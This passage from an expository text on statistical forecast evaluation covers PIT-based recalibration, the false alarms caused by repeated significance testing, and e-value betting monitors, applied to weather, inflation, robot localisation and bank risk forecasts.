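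A check of marginal calibration then helped improve the best method. Its forecasts gave some probability to a wind speed of exactly zero, but hourly averages below 1 m/s almost never occurred. Replacing the distribution with one that gave no probability to exactly zero brought small but consistent gains.

### Recalibration

A forecaster with a record of non-uniform PIT values can use it to correct future forecasts. Let H be the CDF of the past PIT values. Recalibration replaces each new forecast F with

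F̃(y) = H(F(y)).

If 17% of past outcomes fell below the forecaster's 10% quantiles, then H(0.1) = 0.17, and the forecaster's 10% quantile becomes the 17% quantile. The new PIT value is H(u), where u is the old one. If H is continuous and future PIT values also have the CDF H, then H(u) is uniform by the original proof.

Recalibration can produce calibrated forecasts that are useless. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who gets the sign of μ wrong and issues a normal distribution with mean −μ and variance 1. The outcome minus the forecast mean is 2μ plus the daily error, and this sum has variance 5. Recalibration keeps the wrong mean and widens the variance to 5, which makes the PIT values uniform. The 90% intervals are then 7.4 wide, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster, who ignores μ. Recalibration doesn't change the unfocused forecaster's forecasts, because their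 PIT values are already uniform.

The correction H can't add information because it is the same for every forecast, but a correction that depends on known features can. Cucuzzella and colleagues replace F(y) with G(F(y) | x), where x denotes the features. If G were known exactly and μ were the feature, this would turn the climatological forecast into the ideal one.

H also has to be estimated from past outcomes. If 17 of 100 fell below the 10% quantile, the true rate could be between about 10% and 26%, so the correction may be too large.

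Wu and Griffin calculated how much recalibration can improve the logarithmic score. The recalibrated density is f(y) × H′(u), where H′ is the slope of H, so the score improves by ln H′(u). The average improvement is largest when H is the true CDF of the PIT values, and this maximum measures how far their distribution is from uniform. For normal forecasts whose standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.3, the maximum is 0.083 per forecast. If the PIT values are already uniform, the maximum is zero, and errors in estimating H can only make the forecasts worse.

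Wu and Griffin also let H change over time. They compared fixed corrections, re-estimated periodically from all past PIT values, with adaptive ones that respond mainly to recent values. In one simulation, the forecasts alternated between stretches of being too narrow and too wide. They describe the overall histogram as close to flat, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still rejected uniformity in all ten runs, so the errors didn't cancel completely. Fixed corrections improved the logarithmic score by 0.025 to 0.040 per period, and adaptive ones by about 0.11. In the other six simulations, adaptive corrections based only on past PIT values did worse than fixed ones. In some cases they also made successive PIT values more dependent, because each correction reacted to the latest errors.

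Wu and Griffin then recalibrated real forecasts that combined several models. The first set predicted monthly changes in nine currencies against the US dollar, using data from 1990 to 2020. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test didn't reject the original forecasts for any currency. None of the six recalibration methods significantly improved the logarithmic score, and some made it significantly worse, as expected when there is little to correct.

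The second set predicted quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014. The original forecasts were too high and failed three tests of uniformity. They passed after recalibration by any of the six methods, but the PIT values were still correlated over time, and better uniformity didn't always mean better forecasts. A fixed correction with two parameters reduced the largest gap between the empirical CDF of the PIT values and the diagonal from 0.132 to 0.051, and improved the logarithmic score by 0.032 per quarter. A fixed correction with 13 parameters reduced the gap to 0.056 but worsened the score by 0.045, a difference that could be due to chance. Over a shorter evaluation period, the 13-parameter correction reduced the gap from 0.118 to 0.076 but worsened the score by 0.133, which was statistically significant.

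## Testing while outcomes arrive

A weather service gets a new outcome every day, so a checker may update the count and repeat the binomial test each time. If the checker stops at the first rejection, a test at the 5% level rejects correct forecasts more than 5% of the time.

Suppose the checker counts outcomes below the 10% quantile and rejects the forecasts as soon as the one-sided p-value is 5% or less. Within the first 20 outcomes, this happens if at least 2 of the first 3, 3 of the first 8, 4 of the first 14 or 5 of the first 20 are below the quantile. If the forecasts are right, these events have probabilities of 2.8%, 3.8%, 4.4% and 4.3%. But any one of them leads to a rejection, so the probability of a rejection is 5.4% by the eighth outcome, 7.6% by the fourteenth and 9.1% by the twentieth.

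*Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) gives figures for repeated testing that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published in 1969. The binomial column is for a fair coin, so it applies when someone counts outcomes above the predicted median and repeats a two-sided 5% test after each outcome.

| Outcomes so far | False alarms, binomial test | False alarms, test of a normal mean |
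|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The binomial test starts more slowly because a few coin tosses can't produce a small p-value. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the false-alarm rate of such repeated tests can reach 100% if the sample size has no limit. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) warns that someone who tests daily at the 5% level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year. This holds if each test uses only new outcomes, but tests of one growing record reuse earlier outcomes, so their false-alarm rate rises more slowly.

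A checker who plans the number of looks in advance can use a stricter significance level for each one. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives an example in which ten looks at the 5% level produced a false-alarm rate of nearly 20%, and a level of 1.07% per look brought the rate back to 5%. This method doesn't help someone who wants to monitor forecasts indefinitely.

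### Betting against the forecasts

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. You can think of it as the payout from a bet of 1 unit against the forecaster. If the forecasts are right, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against them.

The simplest bet concerns one predicted quantile. Let p be its level and let q be a higher rate, chosen in advance, at which a faulty forecaster's outcomes might fall below it. The e-value for one outcome is

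q/p if the outcome is below the quantile, and (1 − q)/(1 − p) otherwise.

If the forecast is right, its average is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + 1 − q = 1. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the two values are 2 and 0.89. Staking a ninth of one's money at the fair odds of nine to one gives the same result, since a win doubles the money and a loss leaves eight ninths of it.

The checker reinvests everything in the next bet, so the money after t outcomes, Eₜ, is the product of the first t e-values. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often it can grow large. If the forecasts are right, then for any α between 0 and 1,

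P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the checker stops betting once they have 20 units, or after n outcomes if they never get there. Every bet is fair given what has happened so far, and no stopping rule can make a series of fair bets profitable on average, so the checker ends with an average of 1 unit. If the probability of reaching 20 is P, the average is at least 20P, so P is at most 1/20. This holds for every n, so the checker can look after every outcome, reject the forecasts when the product reaches 20, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

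The argument requires only that each outcome, given the past, has probability p of falling below its quantile, which is true for correct one-step-ahead forecasts. The count doesn't have to be binomial.

### The price of stopping at any time

If 17 of 100 outcomes fall below their 10% quantiles, the product is

2¹⁷ × (0.8/0.9)⁸³ ≈ 7.4,

which is well short of 20. The one-sided binomial test for a fixed sample of 100 rejects at 16 such outcomes, but the product needs 19 to be at 20 or more after the hundredth outcome. If the true rate is 20%, that happens 64% of the time, while the fixed test rejects 87% of the time. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to find how many days of data a regulator needs to test a bank's forecasts of expected shortfall.

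The 64% leaves out records in which the product reached 20 earlier and then fell back. If 10 of the 17 outcomes below their quantiles were among the first 40, the product would have been about 30 after the fortieth outcome, and the checker could have rejected the forecasts then. The checker can also continue past 100 outcomes, which the fixed test doesn't allow.

The price also depends on q. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that a product of this type takes about ln(1/α)/μ outcomes to reach 1/α, where μ is the average increase in its logarithm per outcome. If the true rate is 20% and q = 0.2,

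μ = 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044,

so the product takes about 67 outcomes to reach 20. The table gives the results for other choices of q.

| q | Product for 17 of 100 | Outcomes needed if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 2.0 | 296 |
| 0.15 | 8.6 | 85 |
| 0.20 | 7.4 | 67 |
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 160 |
| 0.50 | 0.0000000005 | The product tends to shrink |

With q = 0.5, the checker stakes so much on each bet that the losses outweigh the wins, even though the forecasts are badly wrong. With q = 0.2, the same happens if the true rate is below 14.5%. A poor choice of q makes faults harder to detect but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

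For 17 of 100, q = 0.17 gives the largest product, which is only 10, and choosing q after seeing the outcomes would break the guarantee. The checker may instead start with several values of q and average their products, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. The average for the five values in the table is 3.6. The checker can also re-estimate q before each new outcome from the earlier ones.

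### Using all the PIT values

Arnold and colleagues extend the bet to the whole PIT scale. Before each outcome, the checker chooses a density f on [0, 1], and the e-value is f(u), where u is the new PIT value. If u is uniform, the average of f(u) is the area under f, which is 1. The bet on one quantile is the special case where f has a single step at p.

The best density is the true density of the PIT values, but the checker doesn't know it. Arnold and colleagues estimate it from the earlier PIT values, usually with a beta distribution, whose density can slope, form a U or have a hump. If the estimate is the U-shaped Beta(0.5, 0.5), for example, a new PIT value of 0.02 multiplies the product by 2.3 and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64. Arnold and colleagues set the first ten e-values to 1 because estimates from so few observations are unstable. A kernel estimate is a more flexible alternative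 that smooths the histogram of earlier values without assuming a shape.

For forecasts h steps ahead, neighbouring PIT values can depend on one another, so multiplying all the e-values together isn't valid. Arnold and colleagues instead use subsampling to split the e-values into h series, and multiply within each series. The average of the h products is an e-value at any time fixed in advance, but Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it. A test that can stop at any time therefore rejects calibration only when the average of the highest values reached by each product is at least e ln(h)/α, where e is 2.718. At the 5% level, the threshold is 20 for one step ahead, 38 for two and 135 for twelve.

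In the simulations, outcomes were standard normal, while the forecasts had errors of up to 0.5 in the mean, the spread or both. Each combination of errors was tested on 5,000 simulated records of 360 outcomes each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected biased forecasts more often than the e-values did, but it was less sensitive to errors in the spread. Beta densities generally did better than kernel estimates. The e-values were competitive only when the checker could reject at any point. A checker who looked only at the final product rejected faulty forecasts less often than one who used the classical tests.

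### Weather at 22 German stations

Arnold and colleagues then tested one-, two- and three-day-ahead forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German weather stations. The forecasts came from a 50-member ensemble, with statistical corrections fitted to data up to 2008. Each station had about 1,900 days of later data, and the team used the first 366 days only to estimate the density of the PIT values.

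The one-day wind forecasts for Schwerin had a nearly flat PIT histogram over the whole period, and the final product was close to zero. But at the end of 2011 the product had been above 10⁷. The forecasts were biased throughout, and the direction of the bias changed at about that time, so the two errors nearly cancelled in the histogram. If the forecasts were correct, the probability that the product would ever reach 10⁷ would be at most one in ten million. The study covered 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time, and multiplying by 198 to account for this raises the bound to about 0.00002.

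The product fell after 2011 because the checker was still betting on the old bias. A falling product therefore doesn't mean the forecasts have become calibrated.

For one-day temperature forecasts on the island of Helgoland, the product rose mostly from January to June of each year, when temperatures were often higher than forecast. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated from July to December. The statistical corrections treated April to September as one season and October to March as another, so they did not account for this pattern. For two-day precipitation forecasts in Mannheim, the product grew steadily to 10⁵ because the distributions were too narrow throughout.

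The raw ensembles failed much faster. For wind at Helgoland, a product based on the ranks passed 10⁸ after 24 days for one-day forecasts, 416 days for two-day forecasts and 1,428 days for three-day forecasts. Splitting the record into series explains only part of this increase, so the longer-range forecasts were probably also better calibrated.

### Inflation before and after a shock

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applies the same method to monthly forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. One of its models summarises about 20 economic series with a few common factors. That model's one-month forecasts for the euro area had a Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value of 0.815 over the whole record of about 175 months. The product stayed near 1 for most of that time, then rose sharply from late 2022 and reached about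 10⁷. The distributions had been too narrow during the inflation shock, but the overall test missed this because it also included many earlier months with good forecasts.

The advantage disappears for some forecasts with longer horizons. For twelve-month forecasts based on a rolling mean of euro-area inflation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.01 while the e-values stayed flat. Splitting 175 forecasts into 12 series leaves at most 15 in each, which is very little data for estimating a density. The p-value isn't reliable either, because the test doesn't account for the dependence between overlapping forecasts.

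### Monitors for robots, models and banks

Valentin uses the simple two-valued bet to monitor a robot's estimates of its own position. The robot moves on a plane and represents its position by a cloud of 500 simulated points. Its motion model leaves out a small systematic drift, so the cloud lags behind the true position. At each step, the monitor picks a random direction, projects the cloud and the true position onto it, and checks whether the true position falls inside the cloud's 90% interval. The bet is that fewer than 90% of the true positions will fall inside.

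Valentin ran 20 simulations of 500 steps at each of three levels of drift, with an alarm at 20.

| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median time of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | – |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | Step 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | Step 143 |

The runs at the lowest drift don't measure the false-alarm rate, because the model is wrong there too. Valentin nevertheless takes the absence of alarms in those runs as a sign that false alarms are under control. The monitor also missed the largest drift in more than half of the runs, a poor result for a robot near a cliff. A different alternative rate might have worked better, and Valentin lists the need to choose one as a limitation.

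The same bet on a year of daily temperature forecasts gave an alarm between about day 100 and day 150, after a run of outcomes outside the 90% intervals. The product later fell back below 20, so checking only at the end of the year would have missed the alarm.

Farran's PITMonitor tests whether calibration has changed, not whether the forecasts are calibrated. It ranks each new PIT value among all those so far and tests by betting whether the ranks are uniform. If the distribution of the PIT values never changes, the ranks are uniform whatever that distribution is. A forecaster whose overconfidence never changes therefore has at most the permitted 5% chance of causing an alarm, though a forecaster who improves may cause one.

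Farran simulated 10,000 streams for each of three kinds of change, with 2,500 outcomes before the change and 2,500 after. The monitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. Its average delay was 77 outcomes for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread. An older method, ADWIN, was faster in all three cases (27, 27 and 115 outcomes) and had a false alarm rate of only 0.9%, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms over an unlimited period.

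Control charts, a standard tool in factories, also require the user to choose an alternative. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) adapts a control chart to probability forecasts and notes that earlier work treated doubling or halving the odds as a meaningful change. For a 10% quantile, doubling the odds gives q = 0.18, close to the 0.2 used above.

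Bets on exceedances alone can miss a serious fault in a bank's forecasts, because losses beyond the quantile can grow larger without becoming more frequent. Tests of expected shortfall use the size of these losses, but the usual sequential version also needs the bank's predicted quantile. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) shows that when a regulator lacks this quantile, substituting an estimate can make the bets unfair, even if the expected shortfall forecast is correct and the estimate uses only past data. The 5% guarantee is then lost. The paper instead constructs a bet that needs only the expected shortfall forecast.
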